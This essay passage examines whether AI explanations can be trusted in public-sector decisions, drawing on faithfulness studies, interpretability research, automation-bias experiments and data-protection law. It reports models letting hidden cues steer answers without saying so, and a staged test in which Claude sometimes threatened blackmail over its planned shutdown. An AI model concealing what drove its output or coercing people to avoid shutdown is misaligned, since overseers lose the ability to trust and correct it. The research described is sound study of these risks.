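Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the method to reasoning models in 2025. Its researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including an expert's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Accounts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When further training led models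 to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. His hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and across 498 questions the models changed their answers 10,276 times. Disclosure of the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. He measured disclosure in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale words and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

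| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the second row exists largely because the word search counts any reference to the professor's view as disclosure. A model can note that a professor favours (B) and then present (B) as the result of its own working. An official who reads that would not know that the professor's opinion had determined the answer.

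Absolute disclosure rates also depend on the study's design, so no single rate describes language models in general. Young found 74.8 per cent disclosure for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompts asked only for a choice of option, which left little reason to discuss sources. Either way, an official who sees only the answer misses most of the disclosures.

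The newest test comes much closer to an official's situation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each prompt raised a question on which people differ, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and contained a cue to which side the user preferred. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

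The researchers asked for more than a mention. The reasoning had to state the decision to fit the answer to the preference. If a share $f$ of answers follows the cue, and a share $d$ of those comes with such a statement, the share influenced without saying so is

$$u = f(1-d)$$

With $f = 0.5$ and $d = 0.3$, for example, 35 answers in every 100 follow the cue silently.

In all 15 models, the reasoning stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when it came as raw material. Silent influence was 3 to 21 percentage points more common for cues from tools. A system that searches case files works almost entirely with raw documents that tools return. Suppose an inspector's email said the care home should have closed years ago. If that opinion swayed the summary, these results suggest the model's reasoning would be less likely to disclose its influence than if the regulator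 had typed the same opinion herself.

Instructing a model to be open does not reliably solve the problem. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and say how it shaped the answer. The gap in silent influence between tools and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent influence from user messages increased. They also had a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how far each answer had been fitted to a preference. Given one answer that followed the cue and one that didn't, it would score the one that followed the cue higher 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Seeing the written reasoning as well as the answer raised this by no more than two percentage points, and made no detectable difference for cues from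 tools.

These tests concerned opinions, and a preference differs from a reason for discarding evidence. Another language model did the scoring. A second scorer found more disclosure for every model, but the main pattern held. Gema and colleagues did not test closed models such as Claude and GPT-6.

An authority could run the experiment on its own system. It might have the model grade 200 typed letters from old files for relevance, and then grade copies labelled "handwritten". If the label lowers the grades of 40 letters and appears in the model's stated reasons for ten of them, the disclosure rate is 25 per cent. The authority should also grade the unlabelled letters twice, because some grades will change even without the label.

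### Looking inside the model

A cue experiment can show that a model's account left something out, but not what the model computed. Interpretability researchers try to work that out from the numbers inside the model as it runs.

Circuit tracing follows chains of influence among the numbers a language model computes internally. Anthropic's researchers used it in 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku while the model added 36 and 59. One chain estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, the method schools teach. They said the technique gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

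Some self-reports are accurate, however. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that conversation alone can't distinguish introspection from invention. He therefore added the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's activity and asked the model what it noticed. In some circumstances, the model named the right concept.

A method that Anthropic published in July 2026 gives some idea of what a model can report. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for internal patterns that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer $\ell$ it holds a list of numbers $h_{\ell,t}$ for each token $t$. The researchers calculate how a small change in that list would alter the final layer's list at the same or a later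 token $t'$, and average over many positions in a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying the model's current numbers by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The readout is the few words with the highest scores. The averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to say about a concept, regardless of what it is saying at that moment.

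A word in the readout might accompany the computation without affecting the answer, so researchers also test whether changing the model's internal patterns changes what it says. In one experiment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

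Other information influences the output without passing through these patterns. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Anthropic says these patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. That figure doesn't measure how much of Claude's behaviour they explain, and an official can't use it, or the quarter of prompts in the circuit-tracing study, to estimate how often such methods would account for a selection. Deleting the patterns gives a better idea of which tasks depend on them. Without them, Claude lost almost all its ability to reason in multiple steps, and its summaries became worse than those of a much smaller model, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text and pull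 facts out of a passage about as well as before. Writing a case summary may therefore leave traces that the method can read, but marking a passage as relevant or irrelevant is closer to classification and may leave few.

If the withdrawal email had reached the model, an analyst could look for "retracted" in the readout as the model processed the email. Finding the word would suggest that the model had registered the withdrawal and still left it out. Its absence would prove little, because the method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The paper calls the method approximate and incomplete. The method also can't explain why retrieval excluded the nurse's letter, because the letter never reached the model.

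Anthropic demonstrated the method on its own models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and has released code that works on open-weight ones. The examples involve arithmetic, geography, verse, staged office emails and computer code, but none involves selecting evidence for a public body. An authority that rents a closed model over the internet couldn't run the method, because it never receives the model's internal numbers.

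### Whether people do any better

People also give wrong accounts of their own choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Their explanations closely resemble those of the models that leaned towards (A).

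In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Officials explain their decisions in terms of evidence and aims, and nobody expects them to describe the workings of their brains. Zerilli and colleagues would have machines give explanations at the same level. If a stricter rule keeps out a system that decides better than people do, it harms those whose cases the system would have got right.

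The objection is sound against anyone who demands a complete internal account of a model before an authority may use it. It is a weaker defence of the model's own explanations, because an official's reasons can usually be judged without knowing what went on in her mind. If the regulator writes that she rejected the nurse's letter because hospital timesheets contradict it, anyone can check the timesheets. A chat model's statement that an unseen letter has little bearing on the allegation gives her nothing to check unless she opens the letter, and then she no longer needs the statement. Without the letter, she has to take the statement as a report of what happened, which is the kind of report that both people and models get wrong.

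The closer human parallel is a clerk who says there was nothing important in the post. His account may be no more reliable than the model's, but the authority can't test it by having him open the same post again with no memory of it and one letter typed instead of handwritten. It can easily run that test on software as often as it likes, so requiring it only of software is not much of a double standard.

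### The case for opening up the machine

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) compares models with people to argue for using AI in government. He calls a government scrutable if the people who must oversee it can understand what it does. Courts can't look into an expert's mind, so the law makes experts keep records and give reasons. In his view, this holds experts to account for what they say they did, and the skilled ones learn to write records that will survive review whatever their actual reasoning was. Researchers can, however, examine the inside of a model. If they could show that it had relied only on legally relevant considerations, courts could review the substance of its work and the law could require less paperwork. One of his examples is checking whether a model had actually considered an alternative that a member of the public proposed.

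The *McQueen* case shows the appeal of being able to rerun an assessment, since the Minister's reasons did not reveal that he had not read the original documents. If a model had assessed the same file, an inspector could run it again to test whether McQueen's handwritten request had any effect, which is impossible with a minister.

Present methods can do part of what Caputo hopes for. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, but did not blackmail him. The readout contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When Anthropic's researchers switched off the patterns behind these words and similar ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. They had found a hidden influence on its behaviour and confirmed it by intervention, which is far more than a court can learn from an official's file.

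Showing that a model relied *only* on proper considerations is much harder, because a reviewer would have to rule out every improper one. The Spanish passage shows that a fact can shape a model's output even when changing it in the readable patterns has no effect on that output. A readout that contains neither "handwriting" nor "nationality" is therefore weak evidence that these played no part. Finding a word can mislead too, because "nationality" ought to appear in an asylum case and the legal question is how the model used it. The method also examines only the model, so if a caseworker adopts its summary, her own reasoning remains as opaque as before.

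Caputo concedes that current techniques give limited insight into large models and may never explain them fully, and that this part of his proposal is speculative. The evidence so far doesn't justify relaxing any procedure, but it is a good reason to keep the exact model and its inputs so that somebody can examine them later.

His remedy for invented rationales doesn't require access to a model's internal numbers. An explanation should cite specific evidence, somebody should check the citations against the record, and the authority should test any claim about what drove the output against the system's behaviour in similar cases. The regulator can test the reply about the withdrawal email this way. When the prompt asked for evidence on both sides, moving the email to the top of the list without changing its substance was enough to get the withdrawal into the summary. The substance therefore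 can't be what kept the withdrawal out.

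## Whether officials catch errors when given an explanation

Testing the chat model's reply shows the regulator that it was false, but this helps the care home only if she then reads the withdrawal email and weighs it. Even a faithful explanation may not change her decision, because she may skim it or trust the system more because it gave one. Researchers have studied this mainly by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

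### Accepting a wrong output and missing an absent one

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it, or to miss what it fails to flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) treats it as two classes of error, which psychologists call commission and omission. The regulator makes an error of commission if she adopts a false statement that the care assistant saw all eleven nights herself. She makes an error of omission if she never looks for evidence from the night staff because the system did not show her any.

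In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a simulated flying task. Students watched gauges, and some of the students had a computer aid that prompted them when a reading needed attention. The aid was usually reliable but gave no prompt for a few events that the gauges plainly showed. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of those events, compared with 97 per cent for students without it.

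A 2004 study found a similar effect among professional readers of mammograms. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues had 20 of them examine 60 sets of films with software that marks suspicious areas, while another 19 examined the same sets without it. The readers with the software found fewer of the cancers, and the difference was greatest where the software had failed to mark the cancer correctly. The researchers had deliberately chosen many such failures, so the study does not measure how often the software misses cancers.

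The students and the film readers could have caught the errors by looking harder, because the gauge was on the panel and the cancer was on the film. The regulator can't find the nurse's letter that way, because it isn't among her 1,000 documents. She has to suspect that something is missing and search elsewhere, and nothing on her screen prompts her to do so.

Most explanations don't prompt her either, because they cover items the system has shown. A list of the words that raised a medication chart to the top may help her spot a bad reason for showing the chart, but it contains nothing about the letter. A notice that the system excluded 120 handwritten items and may have misread them would be much more useful, even if it didn't explain any individual score.

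### Experiments with explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI system about as accurate as they were. The participants judged whether reviews were favourable and answered questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw only the system's recommendation, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

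An experiment that measures only accuracy can miss this effect. Suppose, using invented figures, people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with a system that is right on 80, and explanations raise their acceptance of its advice from 70 to 80 per cent, whether the advice is right or wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
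| Correct answers | 62 | 68 |

With an explanation, people give more correct answers because the system is usually right, but they catch fewer of its errors. A supplier could therefore accurately report that explanations improved decisions. Bansal and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found improvements from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the best human-AI team.

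*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes conditions in which explanations help people reject wrong advice. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exits of mazes with a simulated AI that suggested an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the effort of doing the task themselves. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check, people followed wrong suggestions less often. Explanations that took more effort to check helped less, and the pay for a correct answer also made a difference.

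The reasoning about mazes also applies to the regulator's tools, even though a licence decision, unlike a maze, seldom has a right answer that anyone can verify. She can check a source reference in a minute by opening the passage. To check a list of Shapley values, she would have to understand the method and then find out whether it described the ranker accurately, so she will probably take the list on trust.

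Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite evidence that "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept advice, reduce overreliance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested some in 2021, including one that made people give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an authority that chooses software by satisfaction survey may reject the most effective one. An official could also catch omissions by answering first. If the regulator lists the evidence she expects before she opens the summary, "statements from the night staff" will be near the top, and she will notice that the summary cites only one of those staff.

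### The average result across experiments

The largest conventional review of this research is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They combined 370 results from more than 100 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the systems were older than today's language models. They compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The measure, Hedges' $g$, expresses the difference in standard deviations:

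$$g \approx \frac{\text{mean with both} - \text{mean of the better one alone}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

On average, combinations of a human and an AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

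*AutoAnalysis* (2026) continually updates this review, using AI agents to find and screen experiments and extract their results under a protocol fixed in advance. Its estimate for experiments that also tested the AI alone is −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The two intervals overlap considerably, so the lower figure doesn't prove that combinations have become worse. The estimate could also be off if the agents missed eligible studies, which someone could check by sampling the papers they excluded.

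These averages compare the combination with the better of the person and the AI working alone, so a combination can do worse than the AI and still improve on the person. They don't mean that an authority should remove the official. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations beat the better party when people alone did better than the AI alone, and fell short of it when the AI did better. In the care-home case, this supports having the official read the handwritten post herself and leave most of the typed documents to the ranking.

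### Studies of officials and professionals

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who had no legal duty and no backlog. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also tested civil servants in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three Dutch experiments, participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information gave them reason to doubt the prediction. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second 904, and the third 1,345 civil servants.

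None of the experiments found that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second, however, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source if it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. An official who does this may look independent because she rejects a lot of advice, even though her rejections mostly benefit people she already favours.

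The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because it relied on an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have guessed what the experiment was about. The first result does not show that officials are sceptical of software, because people who trust an algorithm and an expert equally may trust both too much.

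De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, who use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families, and the researchers could work out the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

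The score was only a number, so the officials had no explanation to alert them to an error. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records. Human oversight succeeded here because the officials had access to facts outside the system's output. The regulator has such access to the extent that she can search the excluded documents. A faithful explanation of how the system scored her 1,000 documents doesn't give her that access.

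Professionals do worse when a language model writes the advice and they have little else to rely on. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in using AI. Each doctor worked on six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for their diagnoses, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors given sound advice. The trial was small and the model is old, but the fluent advice evidently misled people who knew the subject.

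In the Home Office pilots, practising asylum officials used language-model tools, but specialists had first removed the faulty interview summaries, so the officials had few errors left to catch. In the experiments on reviews, mazes, teachers' contracts and diagnoses, participants could see the whole item, and any fault was in the advice. Those experiments therefore measured errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. An authority can't use any of these studies to determine whether its officials notice missing evidence.

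### Giving reasons for a rejection: the Home Office's IPIC tool

The effort it takes to disagree with a system can matter as much as the explanation. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends the next action that immigration enforcement staff should consider in a case. *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom of information ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, quotes the department's account of how IPIC works. Staff write rules that include or exclude records with certain conditions, managers can narrow the results, and the tool returns them in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

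*Automating the hostile environment: uncovering a secretive Home Office algorithm* (Privacy International, 2024) reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The campaign group relied on user guides and other documents that it obtained in redacted form.

This is good evidence that the workflow favoured acceptance, though it relies on a critic's reading of partly redacted documents. The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that nothing happens after an acceptance until somebody enters the action in the main casework system. These statements are compatible with the evidence because they do not address the explanation that staff must give when they reject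 a recommendation.

Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to write a reason for each one she rejects. Rejecting one in five would add 36 minutes to her day compared with accepting them all. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure increased overreliance, so the extra work may discourage rejections most in the offices with the longest queues. The effect of allowing more time to change a rejection than an acceptance is harder to interpret. An official might hesitate over an acceptance that she can't undo, but a wrong acceptance is also more likely to stand.

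The Home Office sensibly collects reasons for rejections, because repeated rejections on the same ground may show that a rule is faulty. It could keep that benefit and reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons for a random tenth of acceptances. At 48 acceptances a day, that would mean about five reasons, or 15 minutes of work. If officials had to give a reason every time, they would probably paste in a stock phrase. The extra work need not prevent every good rejection, since hotline staff sought a supervisor's approval to override wrong scores.

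Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about what the IPIC tool affects. Privacy International says the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, returns and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives European citizens the right to stay. The Home Office says IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should take up next, never whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. The ICO accepted the Home Office's account and let it withhold the remaining details because people could use them to make their cases look unimportant.

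Home Office officials can accept or reject recommendations only in cases that the rules put forward. If a rule wrongly passes over a case, no official sees a recommendation or has to give a reason. The Home Office checks its rules once a year on a random sample of data, but this can catch such errors only if the sample includes records that the rules left out.

### What an override rate leaves out

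The Home Office answers critics of its AI tools by saying that the tools don't replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. To support such a claim, an authority might publish its override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two officials each review all 1,000.

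| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 50 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 5% |
| Second official | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 5% |

The first official catches half the errors, while the second does no better than if she had rejected every twentieth recommendation unread. A third could reach the same 5 per cent override rate by selective adherence, overriding the system only for people she sympathises with. An override rate near zero is just as hard to interpret, because the system may be excellent or officials may be accepting every recommendation. Setting a minimum rate would make things worse, since officials could meet it by rejecting recommendations arbitrarily.

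To tell which officials catch errors, somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong. The researchers in Allegheny County could recalculate the faulty scores. Other authorities can have a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The sample must include cases in which the first official accepted the recommendation, because those contain the uncaught errors.

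The override rate also misses cases where an official exercises control but agrees with the system. Marsh, who had the search panel, and Doyle, who did not, signed the same order. If the system had recommended revocation, both would have an override rate of zero, although only Marsh had found and investigated the missing evidence. Excluded documents don't enter the calculation either, because nobody can accept or reject an item that the system never put forward.

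### Planting omissions in practice files

An agency can measure directly whether its officials notice missing evidence. It takes closed files and has an experienced official pick one material item in each, such as a witness's withdrawal. Staff then remove that item from the summary, or move it to the excluded set, and check that the rest of the file doesn't give it away. A computer assigns the files at random, and officials work through them as they normally would, half of the time with the explanation the agency plans to provide and half without.

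The official must have a way to find the item, through an index, a search or a list of exclusions. If she has none, nobody in either group will find anything, and the test will only confirm that the software gives officials no means of control. The agency should decide beforehand what counts as detection. A request for "anything else from this witness" should count if it would have produced the withdrawal, but a general remark that the file seems thin should not.

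The agency also needs files with nothing missing, because an official who reports an omission in every file would detect every planted one but waste a great deal of time. Suppose that explanations raise detection from 30 to 50 per cent but also raise false reports on complete files from 10 to 45 per cent. Officials would be more suspicious but worse at telling incomplete files from complete ones, because the difference between the two rates would have shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5.

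Small tests of this kind tempt people to see effects that aren't there. Suppose that officials catch 12 of 40 omissions without explanations and 14 of 40 with them. The rates are 30 and 35 per cent, and the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{40} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{40}} \approx 0.20$$

The true effect could therefore be anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 25. The result doesn't show whether explanations help.

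The agency should choose the smallest improvement that would matter to it and work out the number of files from that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from $p_1 = 0.30$ to $p_2 = 0.50$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with $\bar p = 0.40$ as the average of the two, each group needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 93$$

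files with a planted omission. Detecting a rise to only 40 per cent would take about 356 in each group.

The formula assumes that every reading is independent, but a thorough official will do well on all her files. If each official read ten files in the same group, and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the agency would need $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times as many readings, or about 177 per group. Having each official read some files with explanations and some without removes much of this problem, because the comparison is then largely between her own results. But if she learns from an explanation in the morning to look for handwritten letters, that may also help her with the unexplained files in the afternoon.

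Officials who know they are being tested will be more careful than usual, so their detection rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work. Airports deal with this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage and telling the screener straight afterwards that it was a test. An agency could do the same with live files if the software restored the missing item and alerted the official before she could sign. Otherwise, the test could cause a wrong decision.

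The software should also record what officials open. If those who receive explanations look at the excluded set no more often than the others, the explanations aren't prompting them to search. If they look more often and still miss the item, the list may be too long or the search too poor, and a better explanation won't fix that. Even if explanations clearly help, a detection rate of 50 per cent means officials still miss half of the planted omissions, so the agency has to keep reducing the number of omissions the system makes.

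## What to record and what to tell the person affected

Officials will miss some real omissions, just as they miss planted ones, and the care-home owner may be best placed to notice them. He can do that only if the authority tells him how it chose the evidence. How much the authority must tell him under data protection law depends largely on whether the software, as well as the official, made a decision about him.

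### When a selection counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber. An authority might expect to avoid the rule by having an official sign every decision.

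The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a similar defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score to her but not the factors or their weights, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a lender draws so strongly on a score, producing the score is itself a decision.

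The judges also worried that treating scoring as only a preparatory act would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The care-home regulator can't explain the missing letter either, and nobody looked at the letter before the software excluded it. But the exclusion is harder to call a decision than SCHUFA's credit score. The score assessed the woman herself, whereas the care-home system measures how closely a document resembles a query. A low score also nearly always settled the outcome. Leaving out one letter settles it only if the letter would have changed the official's mind, and this one did not change Marsh's. The gap in protection is also smaller, because the authority that makes the decision runs the software itself and can demand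 an explanation from its supplier.

An exclusion is much more likely to count as a decision if the software filters out people rather than documents. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* calls tools that screen CVs and rank candidates a textbook example of automated decision-making. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, thinks many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. An applicant whom the software rejects has already lost the job, but the home's owner still gets a decision on the rest of his file. Software that rated each witness's honesty would be closer to *SCHUFA*, at least if officials nearly always adopted the rating.

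### The British test of human involvement

*SCHUFA* does not bind British courts, which now have a statutory test. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The *Data Protection Act 2018* sets this test for law enforcement and requires anyone applying it to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated assessment of a person. The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European regulation, sets the same test for other bodies.

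The ICO interprets the test in draft guidance of 31 March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It treats a conclusion as a decision if it is reached after analysis and may influence what somebody does or engage a person's rights. Software does not make a decision when it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. On this reading, a rule that drops every document dated before 1 January would be the authority's own decision. A ranking by embeddings fits the definition more easily, although its effect on the person must still be significant.

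Under the ICO's draft, the person reviewing a decision should do so while there is still time to change it, have the authority to change it, and consider the data it was based on. She should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. The draft therefore leaves little room for the view that an institution can supply the human control by testing and approving a tool.

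Doyle and Marsh both reviewed the case before signing, and both could have refused. Doyle's weak point is her training, since the trainer told her that the software read everything. She may well pass on the data, however, because the ICO's draft guidance refers to the data on which the decision was based, and for her that never included the nurse's letter. An official can therefore be meaningfully involved in weighing the evidence without controlling its selection. The ICO's example is a manager who reviews clocking-in data before she warns an employee about lateness. Her data presumably covers every arrival, so the problem doesn't come up. The final guidance should add that the person must be able to find out what the system left out.

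That guidance is late. Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* says the consultation closed on 29 May and that the ICO had promised a final text for the summer. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the regulator still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

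The ICO lists refusing a licence among decisions with legal effect, and revoking one must count too. If no person was meaningfully involved, the authority must give the owner information about the decision and let him make representations, have a person intervene and contest the result. The care-home file also contains many of the residents' medical details. To base a solely automated decision even partly on those, the authority would probably need a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision.

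None of these special rules apply if the official was meaningfully involved. An authority that says its official was in control therefore has to explain less under them, which gives it a reason to describe its software as mere support. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), says that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that many of these systems retain some human involvement. Many probably do, but the label is not evidence of it. A record of how the person was involved would be, and the draft guidance asks organisations to keep one.

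These rules protect individuals, so a company that held the care home's licence couldn't rely on them. The public-law duty to consider material evidence applies whoever holds the licence.

### What an explanation must contain

The fullest European ruling on explanations concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit too low. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

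The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful. The chat model's explanation that the nurse's letter had little bearing on the allegation would not meet this standard, however clear it was. Neither would a general leaflet about embeddings. An authority could meet it in two sentences: "The software misread the handwriting in this letter and ranked it 1,015th, and the official saw only the first 1,000 documents. A typed copy would have been included."

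A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests. National law may not automatically refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

In 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a new data protection law that allowed public authorities to base decisions about individuals on an algorithm alone, but only under conditions. The authority must have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and in an intelligible form how it was applied to them. The Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval, or on one whose workings cannot be explained without revealing a protected secret.

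This answers part of Matthias's concern about machines that change their own rules. It still allows machine learning, because an authority can approve a model that learned from examples and then stayed fixed. A classifier that kept learning from officials' clicks would be unacceptable as the sole basis for a decision. When a supplier replaces a rented model without notice, the authority loses control of the changes even though the software has not revised its own rules.

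Both rulings concern decisions that a machine makes alone, so neither gives the owner a right to an explanation if the regulator was meaningfully involved. They are still the best available guide to what an explanation of a selection should contain.

The owner also needs the legal ground for the decision. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) compared explanations of food assistance decisions with the eligibility rules in California, where counties must send applicants a notice explaining each decision. They used a language model to turn the rules into logical constraints, and a solver, a program that tests whether constraints can all hold at once, to check the explanations against them. In 50 cases that had gone to appeal, some explanations that looked complete conflicted with the law, and the solver could identify the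 provision involved.

All 50 applicants had contested their decisions, so the study can't show how common faulty notices are. A failed check means the explanation does not justify the decision, although the decision may be right. The method also starts from the facts in the case record, so if nobody found the nurse's letter, an explanation that left it out could pass.

### The AI Act and tools that only sort a file

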